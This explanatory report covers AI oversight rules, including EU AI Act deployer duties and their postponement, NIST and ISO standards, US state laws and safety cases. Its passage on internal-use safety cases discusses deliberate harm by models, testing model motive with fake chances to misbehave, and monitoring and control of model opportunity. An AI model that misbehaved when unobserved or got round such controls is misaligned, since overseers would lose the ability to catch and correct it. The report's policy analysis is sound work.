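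The rules on oversight are more demanding. Article 14 requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A deployer must also suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty would have been useful during Robodebt, though it falls on the organisation and not on a named official. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Reviewers miss so many errors in experiments that an office could appoint a well-trained reviewer and still let most errors through.

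None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start that August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

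Systems already in use when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So if the benefits office launched its system in November 2027 and made no significant changes, its claimants could wait almost three years for these protections. The exemption also gives a private company a reason to keep an old system unchanged, even when a better one is available.

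### A right to the supplier's information

The Omnibus strengthened the Act's rules on cooperation between companies. Under the amended Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Authorities will be able to fine companies that don't.

This gives an office that builds its own system a basis for demanding version notices and logs, but the article doesn't mention either, so the contract should name both. An office that only buys a finished system isn't part of the agreement, so it depends on the seller to ask the model's developer for the right things and pass them on.

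A company that turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not put its system to high-risk use. A supplier could avoid this duty by including that ban in its standard terms. A customer who ignored the ban would have all the duties of a provider without any right to this help.

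Supervision is also split. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems built on them when the same company or group makes both. National authorities supervise most other systems. If the benefits office built its own system on another company's model, and a fault arose from how the model and the office's software interact, two regulators might each see only part of the fault.

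For most high-risk uses outside products, including benefits, the provider assesses its own system. According to the European Union's amending law, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems among these uses. Authorities can ask for a provider's documents, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can get them through those authorities. These checks may well happen only after somebody complains.

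### NIST and ISO standards

Many organisations follow voluntary standards, which could also fill in details that the law leaves open. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. Ziosi and colleagues explain that organisations following it should write down why they are developing a system, what it must do, who has a stake in it and where people will use it. The framework also recommends regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective. But it sets no pass mark, and nobody inspects the results unless a contract or another rule requires it.

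NIST's newer work on AI agents could lead to stricter checks. In August 2025 it proposed adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, to AI, with versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The catalogue already tells organisations to assess whether each control is in place, operates as intended and produces the desired result. To check a rule against paying the wrong account, an assessor who followed it would attempt such a payment instead of just reading the rule. But these controls are mainly about security, so they would probably help more with a stolen password than with an ordinary error, such as a zero dropped from an amount.

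ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To be certified, an organisation needs a policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and a process for fixing the problems they find. An outside auditor checks these arrangements, including whether the organisation evaluates how well they work. But the organisation chooses its own measures, so the benefits office could get a certificate without showing that its caseworkers catch any particular share of errors. Ziosi and colleagues say that standards like this one mainly address AI built for narrow tasks and were largely written before general-purpose models appeared.

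### State laws and voluntary promises in the United States

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has largely the same text. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. A developer could therefore break the law by falling short of an ambitious plan when it would have complied by following a weak one.

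SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's Code of Practice allows between 2 and 15 days, depending on severity. These deadlines help only if the developer notices the incident. OpenAI took months to discover two of the incidents that it rated critical and disclosed in October 2026.

Developers must also send regular reports on internal use, by default every three months. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview was in use inside the company for only six weeks before Anthropic announced it. If reports come every 13 weeks, the chance that a six-week period falls entirely between two of them is

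$$\frac{13-6}{13}\approx0.54$$

or slightly more than half. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

SB 53 doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois' SB 315 goes further, with annual independent audits from 2028.

According to the Associated Press, the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty. The news agency ANI reported that same month that Anthropic had committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to do the same.

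Embedded evaluators could see much more than METR's investigators, who had six days at OpenAI and arrived after the attack. Embedded evaluators might see a warning while people can still act on it. But unless the agreement gives them the right to see every log and to report problems to someone outside the company, the company can decide what they find out.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Is proof required that a control works? | Who checks? |
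|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | From December 2027 | Providers must demonstrate compliance, but reviewers have no minimum catch rate | Usually the provider, with authorities able to investigate |
| SB 53 | In force | The developer sets its own standard | State authorities |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Recommended, without a pass mark | Nobody by default |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | For the management process, using measures the organisation chooses | An outside auditor, if the organisation wants a certificate |

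### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. It is an established practice in industries such as nuclear power and railways. Because the reasoning is written down, an outsider can look for the weak step in it. For one hazard at the benefits office, a short version might look like this:

| Part | Content |
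|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 in 100 payments use the wrong income |
| Argument | If errors were more common than that, comparing a large random sample with the original forms would probably reveal one |
| Evidence | Staff compared 300 payments with the forms and found no errors |

If exactly 1 in 100 payments were wrong, the chance of finding none in 300 would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.05$$

so the evidence supports the claim fairly well. A critic could reply that the staff might overlook errors. If they notice only half, the chance of finding none rises to about 22 per cent, and the case is much weaker. The office could answer by planting known errors in the sample to measure how many its staff catch. It would also have to redo the case after a new model version or a change in the payroll file, since the 300 payments came from the old system.

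Delaney and colleagues suggest a structure for a safety case arguing that a developer can safely use a model internally. Deliberate harm by a model requires means, motive and opportunity, so evidence that any one of them is missing supports the case. Capability tests provide evidence about means. Developers can gather evidence about motive by giving the model fake chances to misbehave and by examining past misconduct. Evidence about opportunity comes from the model's permissions, how it is monitored, and tests of the controls. A safety case can combine checks of the model with checks of the system, and readers can see how much the case depends on each.

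In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training. A developer can't test a finished model before training it, so such a case would have to rely heavily on opportunity, such as which networks the agents can reach. It might have drawn attention to OpenAI's package store. But people writing a safety case can overlook a route, just as sandbox designers can.

### Paperwork, cost and secrecy

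Critics of such requirements worry that organisations will produce documents without making their systems safer. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a typical case in which teams asked to show human oversight point to an organisational chart. The article says the teams should be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person can decide, what makes them step in, whom they contact and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Dan Carroll of Dell Federal complained more broadly at a conference in October 2026 that people often treat security as "a compliance goal, not a culture goal" (MeriTalk).

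Paperwork is still useful if it contains something an outsider can test. An auditor can't learn much from the sentence "a caseworker reviews every payment". But given the claim that caseworkers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the auditor can plant 20 more and see how many they catch.

The burden is heaviest for small organisations. To support the assertion in the safety case, an office with 10,000 claims needs to check about 300 of them, or 3 per cent, while an office with 500 needs to check about 225, or 45 per cent. Large organisations struggle too. At the same conference, an official from the US Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step given cutbacks, but one from Customs and Border Protection insisted that they must.

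The EU has simplified some of the work for smaller providers, who can use a shorter form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. But the amendments left the deployer's duties in Article 26 unchanged, so a small charity that only uses a system gains less. It would probably benefit more if the supplier tested the common parts once and shared the results, so that the charity only had to check its own forms and records.

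Companies also have a legitimate reason to keep some security details secret. They can show these to regulators and auditors in confidence, but the public then has to trust the auditor. Publishing the audit's scope, its conclusion and any penalty would help people judge the audit. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to do part of this by publishing the names of the companies and the main content of its enforcement decisions.

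### Do audits and mandatory logs reduce harm?

No study seems to have compared harm from AI with and without audits or mandatory logs. Records helped OpenAI and Hugging Face work out what happened in the July 2026 attack, but both companies already kept those records, and the records didn't prevent it.

Better evidence comes from pollution control. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan describe a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and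 the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment suggests that audits can reduce harm but may achieve little when the company picks and pays the auditor. AI is harder to audit than a chimney, whose smoke inspectors can measure directly and compare with a legal limit. Illinois' audits and the White House Accord will also depend on who hires the auditor and whether anyone repeats the tests.

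Researchers could study the effect of mandatory logs by comparing similar systems launched shortly before and shortly after the EU's rules start to apply on 2 December 2027. They could measure how many wrong decisions each system made and how long people took to correct them. Organisations with weak controls might rush to launch before the deadline, which would make the rules look more effective than they are. Researchers would therefore need error rates from before the deadline, and hardly anyone will have those unless deployers start measuring now.
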